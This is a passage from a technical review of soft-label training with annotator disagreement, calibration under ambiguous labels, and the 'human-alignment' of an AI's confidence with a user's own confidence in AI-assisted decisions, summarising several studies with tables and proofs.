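The votes do not have to be averaged before training. If the network is trained on the ten votes one at a time, its average loss is −0.7 ln m(blast) − 0.3 ln m(non-blast), which is the soft-label loss. Training on individual votes therefore favours the same probabilities, though with noisier steps, whereas a majority label discards the 7–3 split. The same reasoning applies to recalibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that a version of temperature scaling using one annotation per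 example matched the calibration achieved with full label distributions.

### Label smoothing as a comparison

Label smoothing softens labels without asking anyone about the image. With K classes and a smoothing factor β, the new label is

h(smoothed) = (1 − β) · h(hard) + β/K.

With ten classes and β = 0.05, label smoothing assigns 95.5% to the labelled class and 0.5% to each of the others. A sharp photograph of a deer gets the same soft label as a blurred one that might show a dog. Collins and colleagues point out that smoothing also makes "ship" as likely as "dog" for a picture of a deer.

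Label smoothing can make a network less confident, because the gradient reaches zero when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 95.5% instead of 100%. But smoothing doesn't show the network which images people find ambiguous. If it improves a score as much as human labels do, the improvement from human labels probably doesn't depend on what the annotators knew about each image.

### Votes and probabilities for photographs

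Peterson, Battleday and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10H votes, about 51 for each of 10,000 photographs, in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019). According to Pavlovic and colleagues, this improved accuracy, calibration and robustness. Collins and colleagues report that networks trained on the vote-based labels also generalised better than those trained on several kinds of artificial soft labels, including labels from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

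Collins and colleagues tested whether probabilities from about six people could replace the 51 votes. They trained networks on 7,000 photographs but changed the labels of only 900, mostly ambiguous ones, and kept the original hard labels for the other 6,100. The table gives averages over three network designs, each trained five times and tested on 3,000 other photographs.

| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy to people's votes | Calibration error |
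|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| About 51 votes per image | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Probabilities from about six people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, where an answer counts as correct if it matches the annotators' top choice. Both kinds of human label reduced this error by about a quarter, but so did uniform labels, which give every class the same probability and so contain no information about the photograph. The better calibration therefore seems to come mostly from no longer training the network to be certain about 900 doubtful images. The annotators' knowledge did improve cross-entropy, which was clearly better with both kinds of human label than with uniform ones.

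Label smoothing gave a similar result. Collins and colleagues compared it with human labels in a version of the experiment where each training step used one randomly chosen annotator's answer. On the 3,000 photographs, smoothing had the lowest calibration error, 0.175 compared with 0.194 for votes and 0.184 for stated probabilities, but the highest cross-entropy, 1.37 compared with 1.29 and 1.28. These figures are uncertain enough that the calibration ranking could easily change. Even so, a gain in calibration is weak evidence that a network has learned where people are unsure.

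Asking six annotators for exact probabilities may not be worth the time. Collins and colleagues simulated people who named their two most likely classes without giving probabilities, and the resulting labels gave both classes equal weight. The cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.29 when the labels used the stated probabilities for both classes. The estimated labelling time for six people fell from 154 seconds per image to 77. Probabilities helped more when there was only one annotator. The network's loss after a small, deliberate distortion of the pixels was then 12.6 with a probability label and 19.2 with a single vote.

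### Separating softness from corrected labels

Collecting new annotations can also correct old mistakes. If most new annotators read a digit labelled "7" as a "1", a network trained on their votes may improve because its target class has changed, whether or not the new label is soft. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Any gain from using the majority labels comes from the changed classes, and any further gain from using the soft labels comes from their softness.

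They trained on about 2,100 ordinary digits and 1,700 artificially blended ones, chosen to include many difficult images. The table shows results for LeNet, the most accurate of their three small networks, averaged over six training runs. Accuracy is agreement with the new majority label, and an image is contested if its annotators disagreed.

| Test images | Accuracy: original labels | Accuracy: new majority | Accuracy: soft | KL: original labels | KL: new majority | KL: soft |
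|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unanimous | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary, contested | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Blended, unanimous | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Blended, contested | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

For ordinary digits, changing the class did not improve accuracy, while softness added 1.6 points on unanimous images and 2.9 on contested ones. For blended digits, changing the class added 14.8 points on unanimous images and softness added 4.0; on contested images, each added 4.4. If only the original and soft labels had been compared, all of these gains would have appeared to come from softness.

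The accuracy gain on unanimous images is surprising, because hard and soft labels are identical when everyone agrees. The gain must come from the contested images in the training set. A hard label trains the network to treat a digit halfway between 4 and 9 as a definite 4, which may distort how it classifies clearer digits. The gain is uncertain, though, because the test set has only about 80 unanimous blended digits, so four points is about three images.

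Soft labels reduced the divergence from people by about half or more on contested digits and hardly changed it on unanimous ones. This is evidence that soft labels don't just make a network more cautious about everything, since general caution would have increased the divergence on unanimous images. Confidence on the training images followed the same pattern. For ordinary digits, switching from majority labels to soft labels lowered average confidence from 96% to 79% on contested images, but only from 99% to 96% on unanimous ones.

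For the ordinary digits, the original labels record what the writer meant to write, so models can also be tested against labels that the annotators did not decide. On contested digits, LeNet's Brier score against these labels was 0.425 after training on the original labels, 0.454 with new majority labels and 0.370 with soft labels. Lower scores are better, so training on soft labels improved predictions of the writer's intention. Because the Brier score combines calibration and resolution, these results don't show how much of the improvement was in calibration.

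Soft labels generated by a model did not have the same effect. The blended digits came with such labels, and networks trained on them remained far from people's answers (see the "original labels" columns). The networks' confidence was also almost unrelated to how many annotators were unsure. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to medical images, where the causes of ambiguity differ.

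### Sentences and politeness

In *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on tasks where annotators' disagreement may be legitimate. They used the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, messages rated for politeness, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs selected to cover a wide range of disagreement. A fixed pretrained model turned each item into a list of numbers. They then trained a small network to classify the items from these numbers, using either majority labels or the full distribution of annotators' answers.

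Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two tasks. Divergence from the annotators fell on all three tasks, by 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs. The average reduction is therefore about 20%, although the paper reports it as 32%.

The networks also became somewhat more likely to be uncertain about the same items as people. The correlation between human and model entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on sentence pairs, from 0.23 to 0.29 on politeness and from 0.35 to 0.49 on photographs, so the match was still loose after soft-label training. Singh and colleagues suggest that more annotations per item strengthen the effect, since the correlation rose most on the sentence pairs, which have 100 annotations each. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate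 the effect of annotation count.

Networks trained on majority labels began to overfit earlier than those trained on soft labels. Their loss on held-out items started to rise while the soft-label networks' loss was still falling, as expected if hard labels keep pushing a network towards certainty. In a simulation, *Learning with Confidence* found potential benefits of soft labels, particularly for small samples and for data in which one class is much rarer than another.

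### Experts' doubts and a network's errors

To determine a blood type, a technician mixes blood with a reagent and checks whether the cells clump together. In *Expert-aware uncertainty estimation for quality control of neural-based blood typing*, Zaychenkova, Iarchuk and colleagues (2024) collected 3,139 images of these reactions and took the true results from the donors' medical records rather than from the annotators. Six experts rated every image as definitely negative, probably negative, too difficult to answer, probably positive or definitely positive. The researchers converted these ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaged them.

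Two papers develop the method further: *Improving Uncertainty Estimation with Confidence-Aware Training Data* (Korchagin, Zaychenkova and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers train several networks on the hard labels, then continue training a copy of each on the experts' average ratings. The original networks still classify the images, so accuracy stays the same. The copies help estimate when a classification is likely to be wrong.

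The estimate uses the law of total variance. If M networks give probabilities pᵢ with average p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right measures how much the networks disagree, and the second measures how unsure they are individually. For two networks that give 60% and 80%, the terms are 0.01 and 0.20, which add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Khalin and colleagues take the first term from the networks trained on hard labels and the second from the copies trained on experts' ratings. The sum can still rank images by their risk of error, although it is no longer the variance of a single prediction.

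In the 2026 study, the copies improved this ranking. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong classification had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one was 90.0% when both terms came from hard-label networks and 94.2% when the second term came from the copies. Using the experts' actual ratings for the second term also gave 94.2%, so on blood typing the copies replaced those ratings with no loss on this measure.

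A laboratory might want the network to classify only as many images as it can with 99% accuracy, leaving the rest to technicians. In the 2024 experiment, technicians would have had to check 48% of the images if the laboratory ranked them by the networks' disagreement alone. Adding the copies' uncertainty reduced this to 20%. Adding the experts' actual ratings reduced it to 9%, although the experts' ratings alone would have left 36% to check. The combination works much better because the experts' uncertainty and the networks' disagreement identify partly different errors, so an aid that only matched the experts' uncertainty would miss some errors that the networks' disagreement can identify.

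Choosing experts carefully may matter more than having many of them. Khalin and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of images rejected, then measured the area between each method's curve and that of a perfect error detector. A smaller area is better. The area was 2.37 thousandths with all six experts' ratings, 2.49 thousandths with the most accurate expert's alone, and about 4.6 thousandths on average with a single expert's. However, the researchers identified the most accurate expert from the same dataset, so a laboratory choosing an expert in advance might do less well.

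The method helped less on some other tasks. For yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, the chance of ranking an error above a correct answer rose only from 70.9% to 73.2%. It was 81.8% when the experts' own answers were available. This task had only 450 training questions and two experts. The area above the curve shrank by 7% for outlining lung nodules on scans, but for outlining parts of the retina it was a third smaller than with the best alternative.

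None of these rankings measures calibration, because halving every uncertainty score would leave the order unchanged. Korchagin and colleagues also measured the ECE of the hard-label networks against the medical records. It was 0.025, and three standard recalibration methods barely changed it. They found that the experts' ratings were distributed differently in the training and test sets. When they divided the images so that both sets had the same mix of ratings, ECE fell to 0.017, and the best recalibration method reduced it to 0.012. Part of the drop may come from the change in test images. Still, the experiment suggests that experts' doubts can be useful without training on them, as a way to check that the cases used for recalibration are as difficult as those the aid will be used on.

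### When human doubt teaches little

People may also be unsure because a question is unanswerable or a picture is of poor quality, and such items might teach a model very little. In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Ten people had answered each question and said whether they were certain. The researchers scored "yes" as 0.99, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.01. They averaged the scores of everyone who gave the same answer, then averaged these figures over the different answers. They classed items with a final average of 0.33 or lower as highly uncertain.

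This measure reflects how unsure each person is about their own answer, and disagreement between people has little effect on it. In one example, five people described some uniforms as navy blue, three as blue and white, and two as black. Average confidence in these answers was 0.99, 0.83 and 0.26 respectively, so the item scored 0.69 and counted as having low uncertainty, although only half of the people gave the most common answer. The contested digits and sentences in the other studies could therefore fall into any of the three groups.

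Lan and colleagues fine-tuned models on equal numbers of items with low, medium and high uncertainty. The low-uncertainty items produced the best models and the high-uncertainty items the worst. Adding high-uncertainty items to the other two groups also reduced performance, but the reduction was clear only on a measure that the researchers had introduced. This measure multiplies the standard accuracy score by people's average confidence in the answer, so a model scores lower for giving a popular answer that people were unsure about. On standard accuracy, the differences were marginal. The evidence that highly uncertain items add little is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make models worse.

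The researchers' training method, HaDola, starts with human labels for 5% of the items. It then filters out items that it estimates to be highly uncertain, has the model label the rest, and removes labels that seem likely to be wrong. With the model Qwen2.5-VL, HaDola scored 76.8 on the confidence-weighted measure, compared with 72.2 when random selection replaced the filter. HaDola's loss includes a penalty for distance from people's confidence, and replacing this loss with ordinary cross-entropy reduced the score to 72.4. Human uncertainty was therefore useful both for choosing items and as a training target. The experiment with the three groups does not test whether the highly uncertain items would have been more useful with soft labels than with hard labels.

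### Why soft labels can both improve and worsen calibration

The table compares the main results, with arrows from the hard-label result to the soft-label result. The digit results are for LeNet and use the original labels as the baseline, so the gains in accuracy and agreement include the effect of correcting classes.

| Study and task | Accuracy | Calibration or a related score, and the truth used | Agreement with people |
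|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, photographs, 51 votes each | Measured by cross-entropy instead | Calibration error 0.277 → 0.201, against annotators' top choice | Cross-entropy 2.03 → 1.33 |
| Collins and colleagues, photographs, six people's probabilities | Measured by cross-entropy instead | Calibration error 0.277 → 0.203, against annotators' top choice | Cross-entropy 2.03 → 1.37 |
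| Pavlovic and colleagues, contested ordinary digits | 73.9% → 76.6% | Brier score 0.425 → 0.370, against the writer's intention | KL 2.21 → 0.67 |
| Singh and colleagues, sentence pairs | 51.8% → 55.3% | None | KL 0.37 → 0.32 |
| Singh and colleagues, politeness | 52.0% → 52.0% | None | KL 0.43 → 0.36 |
| Singh and colleagues, photographs | 78.5% → 78.1% | None | KL 0.60 → 0.41 |
| Khalin and colleagues, blood typing | Unchanged by design | Errors ranked above correct answers 90.0% → 94.2%, against medical records | None |
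| Lan and colleagues, questions about pictures | Little affected by highly uncertain items on the standard measure | KL to people's stated confidence, which the paper calls calibration | Best after training on low-uncertainty items |
| Epping and colleagues, blood cells | Higher with recalibrated soft labels | Trade-off with agreement, against the class on which three pathologists agreed | Closer to experts |

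Some of the disagreement is about what "calibration" means. Baan and colleagues, Pavlovic and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues use it mainly for closeness to people's answers. Soft-label training directly minimises the distance from those answers, so it should improve calibration in this sense whenever the network generalises well.

Even studies that measure confidence against correctness differ in what they treat as the truth and which network they use for comparison. In a hypothetical group of images, annotators give the favoured class 70% on average. A network trained on hard labels gives that class 99%, and one trained on soft labels gives it 70%. The table shows how far each network's confidence would be from three possible truths.

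| Network | Gap if the class is right 75% of the time | Gap if it is right 94% of the time | Gap from a randomly chosen annotator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, 99% | 24 points | 5 points | 29 points |
| Soft labels, 70% | 5 points | 24 points | 0 |
| Soft labels, then recalibrated to the true frequency | 0 | 0 | 5 or 24 points |

Soft labels improve calibration compared with hard labels if the class is right 75% of the time, but make it worse if the class is right 94% of the time. The effect reverses at 84.5%, halfway between the two networks' confidence. Ambiguous photographs are more likely to fall below such a threshold, and cells on which all the experts agree are more likely to fall above it.

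Even when the truth is fixed at 75%, the conclusion depends on which networks are compared. The soft-label network is better calibrated than the hard-label one, so a researcher who compares those two will report that soft labels improve calibration. Recalibrating the soft-label network improves its calibration again but moves it five points further from the annotators, so a researcher who compares the versions before and after recalibration will report that agreement with people makes calibration worse.

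## When the AI's confidence fits the user's own confidence

A doctor who consults a decision aid usually already has an opinion about the cell. The final decision depends on both the doctor's confidence and the aid's. Even a well-calibrated aid can be hard to combine with the doctor's judgment.

### Two confidences, one decision

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) models a user who looks at a case and forms a confidence H that it is positive, for example that a cell is a blast. The AI then shows its own confidence B, and the user decides whether to act as if the case is positive. H takes only a few levels, such as low, medium and high, because behavioural studies suggest that people's confidence comes in a few distinct steps. The user may also know things that the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history.

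Let L₀ be the cost of acting on a cell that is not a blast, compared with leaving it alone, and L₁ the cost of failing to act on a blast. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of a blast is above

c = L₀ / (L₀ + L₁).

The user with the 80% threshold in the earlier examples has L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1. A user who only wants to be right as often as possible has L₀ = L₁ = 1 and a threshold of 50%.

A policy is a rule that gives a decision for every pair of confidences. It is monotone if raising either confidence never changes the decision from acting to not acting. A doctor who would treat a patient when both confidences are 70% should also treat the patient when both are 80%, all else being equal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect rational users to follow monotone policies, since both confidences are supposed to measure the chance of the same event.

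### A calibrated AI that defeats every monotone policy

In this invented example, a user and an AI judge whether each of 250 cells is a blast. The user has two levels of confidence, and the AI's confidence is either 40% or 80%.

| | User less confident | User more confident | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives 40% | 30 blasts of 50 (60%) | 10 blasts of 50 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| AI gives 80% | 30 blasts of 50 (60%) | 90 blasts of 100 (90%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
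| All cells | 60 of 100 (60%) | 100 of 150 (67%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, as the last column shows. The user's confidence is also informative, because blasts are more common where it is higher. But among the cells to which the AI gives 40%, blasts are three times as common where the user is less confident.

With a threshold of 50%, the best policy is to call every cell a blast except when the AI gives 40% and the user is more confident. This policy is right for 190 cells, or 76%. It is not monotone, because at an AI confidence of 40%, a rise in the user's confidence changes the answer from "blast" to "non-blast". Only six fixed policies are monotone in this table. The best of them follows the AI alone and is right for 180 cells, or 72%.

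This pattern could arise if a single feature misleads the user. Suppose some mature cells look like blasts to the user, and the AI can't distinguish them from some real blasts. The AI gives every cell in this mixed group a 40% chance of being a blast, while the user is most confident that the mature ones are blasts.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such cases exist. A better AI may not solve the problem. It can occur even when the AI's confidence is the true probability given all the information it has, because the user's confidence also depends on other information and on chance.

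### Human-alignment

Human-alignment rules out such reversals. The AI is perfectly aligned with a user if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′).

In words, if neither confidence is lower in one group of cells than in another, blasts must be at least as common there.

Real data rarely satisfy this exactly, so the definition includes a tolerance α (unrelated to the α of the LLO function). An AI is α-aligned if the left side never exceeds the right by more than α, after setting aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence. In the table, the largest violation is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so if no cases are set aside, the AI is α-aligned only when α is at least 0.40.

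The main theorem states that an α-aligned AI always allows a monotone policy whose average payoff falls short of the best policy's by at most

α · (L₁ + 1.5 L₀).

For a user who cares only about accuracy, this is 2.5α. With perfect alignment it is zero, so some monotone policy is optimal. Here is a simplified version of the proof for this user, whose threshold c is 50%.

1. For each level h of the user's confidence, find the lowest AI confidence t(h) at which the chance of a blast reaches 50%, either at level h or at any lower level.
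2. Let the user act whenever the AI's confidence is at least t(h). A higher h includes more levels in the search, so t(h) can only fall or stay the same. The policy is therefore monotone.
3. When the AI's confidence is below t(h), the chance of a blast is below 50%, so not acting is right.
4. When it is at or above t(h), some pair of confidences that are no higher has a chance of at least 50%. By alignment, the chance for the current pair is at least 50% − α. Acting at a chance of 50% − α is right with that probability, while not acting is right with probability 50% + α, so the loss is at most 2α.
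5. The cases set aside make up at most α/2 of the total and cost at most one unit each. The total loss is at most 2α + α/2 = 2.5α.

The guarantee is useful only when α is small. An α of 0.02 limits the loss of accuracy to five percentage points. In the invented table, α is 0.40 and the limit is 100 points, although the actual loss is only four. A monotone policy might therefore do badly when the alignment error is large, but it can also lose little accuracy.

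### Calibrating within each level of the user's confidence

Ordinary recalibration can't repair misalignment because it adjusts all the AI's confidence values with a single increasing curve. This leaves their order unchanged, and alignment depends only on that order. The correction has to vary with the user's level of confidence.

Multicalibration, a concept from research on algorithmic fairness, requires a model to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the levels of the user's confidence. When the AI gives cells a 70% chance of being blasts, about 70% of them must be blasts, both among the cells the user is less confident about and among those the user is more confident about.

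This is enough for alignment. Suppose each stated probability b is within α/2 of the observed frequency at every level h of the user's confidence. Then the frequency is at most b + α/2 for a pair (h, b) and at least b′ − α/2 for a pair (h′, b′). The first frequency can therefore exceed the second by at most b − b′ + α, which is no more than α when b ≤ b′.

In the invented example, a multicalibrated AI would give 60% to every cell the user is less confident about. For the other cells, it would give 20% instead of 40%, and 90% instead of 80%. The user could then call a cell a blast whenever the AI gives more than 50%. This policy is monotone and reaches the full 76%. However, the AI must know the user's confidence before showing its own to make this adjustment.

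Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe two algorithms. The first divides the cases at each level of user confidence into bins by the AI's confidence. It looks for a sufficiently large bin whose average confidence differs too much from the observed frequency, shifts every confidence in that bin by the difference, and repeats until no such bin remains. The second, simpler algorithm sorts the cases at each level of user confidence by the AI's confidence, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces the AI's confidence in each bin with the observed frequency there.

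Both algorithms need cases where the outcome is known and the user has stated their confidence. The formula for the second algorithm implies that, with four levels of user confidence and five bins at each, about 6,700 such cases per level would guarantee an α of 0.1 with 95% certainty. Halving α roughly quadruples this number. Such worst-case guarantees usually require more data than a real application needs, but this many cases would be hard to collect for an individual doctor.

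### Alignment without agreement, and agreement without use

An AI that repeats the user's confidence agrees with the user perfectly, with a total variation distance of zero on every case. It is also perfectly aligned, as long as blasts are more common where the user is more confident, but it gives the user no new information. With this AI, the user in the invented example could do no better than call every cell a blast, which is right 64% of the time, compared with 72% for the calibrated but misaligned AI. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares a monotone policy with the best policy that uses the same two confidences. When the AI's confidence is a copy of the user's, even the best policy can use only the user's information.

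An AI that gives 100% to every blast and 0% to every other cell is perfectly aligned with any user, but it disagrees strongly with a user who is often unsure. Alignment therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, and someone choosing between aids needs to check both how well each one separates the classes and how well it is aligned.

### Evidence from four existing tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on an existing dataset in which people gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 US participants, who were all told that the advice was 80% accurate. The "AI" was really a noisy average of about 50 other people's confidence.

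The table shows the largest alignment violation and the ECE of the advice for each task. The last three columns give the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Task | Largest violation | ECE | User alone | AI alone | User with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which US city a photograph shows | 0.013 | 0.066 | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
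| Period of a painting | 0.058 | 0.084 | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 0.224 | 0.085 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0.298 | 0.109 | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

At every level of initial confidence, users moved their answers upwards more when the AI's confidence was higher. This supports the assumption that users follow monotone policies.

The evidence that alignment improves decisions is weaker. Users with AI help did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best, and only by 0.3 points. But they fell just 0.1 points short of the AI on the income task, where alignment was worst, and 4.7 points short, the largest gap, on the painting task, where alignment was second best. The ECE also rises from task to task in the same order as the alignment violations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of alignment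 from that of calibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for caution because the data don't show whether better alignment would improve decisions on a given task.

### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used an online card game designed to vary alignment within one task. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The game drew one card from the pile, and players guessed its colour and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point. Each point earned was worth £0.12.

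The AI was calibrated by design. For each of its 12 confidence values, there were two kinds of pile, one with somewhat more red cards than that value indicated and one with fewer by the same amount. Three groups of about 100 players each had the same AI and the same kinds of pile, so the AI was equally accurate for all three, and the groups differed only in the choice of visible cards.

In the least aligned group, the visible cards were biased towards the AI's figure. The game tended to show too few red cards when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure, and too many when it had fewer. Among piles with the same AI confidence, players therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely, as in the invented table. A second group saw cards biased away from the AI's figure, and a third saw an unbiased selection.

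A fourth group's cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but its AI was adjusted with the second multicalibration algorithm. The adjustment used data from another 302 players, which brought the total number of players to 703. The researchers excluded 42 of these 302 for unusual answers to simple test rounds, leaving about 6,200 games.

The preprint, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), also gives each group's ECE.

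| Group | Largest violation | Average violation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Cards biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Cards biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Same bias, adjusted AI | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

The least aligned group had a lower ECE than the two better aligned groups, so poor calibration can't explain its worse results.

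The researchers counted a guess as right if it named the colour with more cards in the whole pile. When a player's initial guess was wrong, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in each of the two better aligned groups than in the least aligned one. When the initial guess was right, the final guess was right one or two points less often in the better aligned groups. The AI thus corrected many more mistakes in those groups but also misled players slightly more often.

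However, these groups differed in more than alignment. Cards biased towards the AI's figure tend to make players err on the same piles as the AI, so the AI has fewer of their mistakes to correct. The researchers found that players and the AI disagreed more widely in the better aligned groups. They also calculated how accurate the best monotone policy would have been in each group, and the results barely differed. The limit described by the theorem therefore explains little of the 15-point gap.

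Comparing the adjusted and unadjusted AI is a cleaner test, because the players saw cards chosen in the same way. Adjustment cut the average violation by about two thirds and the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. The rate of good final guesses rose by about two points, whether the initial guess was wrong or right. The evidence that adjustment helped was strong when the initial guess was right but weak when it was wrong, with odds of only about 2.6 to 1 in the latter case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that finer bins or more data might produce a larger gain. The experiment supports a small benefit from adjustment in a simple game, but gives much less support for attributing the whole 15-point difference to alignment.

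### Learning when to trust the AI

A good monotone policy helps only if the user finds it, and 24 rounds give little time to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how alignment affects the difficulty of learning. It measures regret, the total payoff a learner is expected to lose over T decisions compared with always following the best policy.

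Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right decision separately for every pair of confidences. If the user has |H| levels and the AI has |B|, no learner can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

√(|H| · |B| · T).

Under perfect alignment, the best policy at each level of the user's confidence is a threshold on the AI's confidence. With four user levels and 100 AI levels, the learner needs to find four thresholds instead of 400 separate decisions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than

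√(|H| · T · log T),

however many levels the AI has. If the user has few enough levels relative to T, the bound improves to √(T · log T).

After each case, the algorithm calculates how well every possible threshold would have performed so far at that level of user confidence, and uses the best one next time. This is efficient because a single outcome provides information about all the thresholds. If the AI gives a cell a 70% chance of being a blast and it turns out to be one, every threshold below 70% would have classified it correctly and every higher one incorrectly. The bounds give growth rates without constants, so they don't show how many cases a doctor would need.

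The researchers replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks in random order. In all four card-game groups and every earlier task except the income task, the algorithm had lower regret than a learner that treated each pair of confidences separately. None of the data was perfectly aligned, but the algorithm needs only a weaker condition, that at each level of the user's confidence, positive cases become more common as the AI's confidence rises.

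The invented table meets this weaker condition. When the user is less confident, blasts make up 60% of the cells at both AI values. When the user is more confident, their share rises from 20% at the lower AI value to 90% at the higher one. An algorithm with a separate threshold for each level of user confidence could therefore learn the 76% policy, which no monotone policy matches. A person might find that policy harder to accept, because it requires higher AI confidence when the user is more confident.

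These results concern algorithms, and the replayed data don't show how quickly people learn. The analysis also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the user decides. This is true when a doctor starts an antibiotic and a laboratory culture later shows whether the infection was resistant, but not when doctors can learn whether a treatment works only from the patients who receive it.

### Combining and delegating instead of advising

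A hospital could also combine the person's and the AI's answers by formula, or assign each case to one of them. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine whether these arrangements preserve calibration. They assume that the person and the AI are each calibrated within some grouping of the cases, but that the person gives only a class, not a probability.

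Suppose two types of cell are equally common, and 60% of one type and 90% of the other are blasts. The AI can't distinguish them and gives 75% to both. The person can, and answers "blast" for 60% of the first type and 90% of the second, without knowing which individual cells are blasts. Among all cells that the person calls blasts,

(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.6 + 0.9) = 78%

really are. A combined prediction of 78% is therefore right on average, but it is 18 points too high for the first type and 12 points too low for the second. The person's one-word answer has lost the distinction. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this happens generally: the best combination stays calibrated for the groups that the AI's output distinguishes, but not for those that only the person distinguishes. Asking for several independent answers would recover more of the person's knowledge.

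Another method, by Kerrigan and co-workers, uses Bayes' rule to combine the AI's probabilities with a table of how often people confuse each pair of classes. It assumes that, within each true class, the person's answers are independent of the AI's. If both rely on the same features of an image, the method counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident.

Because of this, combining a person's answers with those of a better calibrated AI can give worse results. Nalisnick and colleagues combined people's answers on the noisy photographs of ImageNet-16H with those of an image classifier, whose calibration they varied by temperature scaling. The combined answers were most accurate when the classifier's ECE was 0.22 and best calibrated when it was 0.10, although some versions of the classifier had an even lower ECE. On images of skin lesions, they replaced the person with a simple statistical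 model that used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position. Here, the best calibrated image classifier gave the best combined results. This difference fits the theory, but the skin lesion result still needs testing with real doctors.

A rule that assigns each case to the person or the AI avoids mixing their predictions, but it has to identify where each is better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rule only needs to determine whether the person's chance of being right on a case is above or below the AI's confidence, not what that chance is exactly. The rule has to make finer distinctions when the person's expertise is more specialised.

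A rule for dividing cases between an AI and a person can't make the best choices if it lacks information that only the person has. Suppose an AI is right on 85% of a group of cells that look alike. With the patients' records, a doctor is right on 95% of half of them and 65% of the rest, an average of 80%. A rule that uses only the images will send every cell to the AI and reach 85%. A rule that also used the records could send the first half to the doctor and the rest to the AI, and reach 90%.

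Nalisnick and colleagues doubt that multicalibration is a general solution to these problems. It builds the person's knowledge into the AI's output, which weakens the reason for involving the person. In the invented example of the 250 cells, the user could reach 76% after the adjustment just by following the AI. The adjustment still required the user's confidence, so the user's judgment still mattered even though the final decision became automatic. If a hospital could record the missing information, such as the patient's history, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting it only for cases near the boundary between those sent to the AI and those sent to the person.

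## What people do with the confidence they are shown

Human-alignment theory assumes that users make sensible use of both their own confidence and the aid's. Real users may ignore an aid's confidence or rely on it too much, and seeing it may also change how sure they are of their own judgment. Researchers have tested these possibilities in experiments, mostly with members of the public doing short online tasks.

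### Does accurate confidence help?

Showing people an AI's uncertainty along with its prediction seems to help them slightly more than showing the prediction alone. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, had 445 people judge cases involving income, credit risk or whether a student would pass a course. One group had no AI help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third also saw a graphic of its uncertainty. Each person made 40 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right. The prediction alone raised accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty raised it a little more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction.
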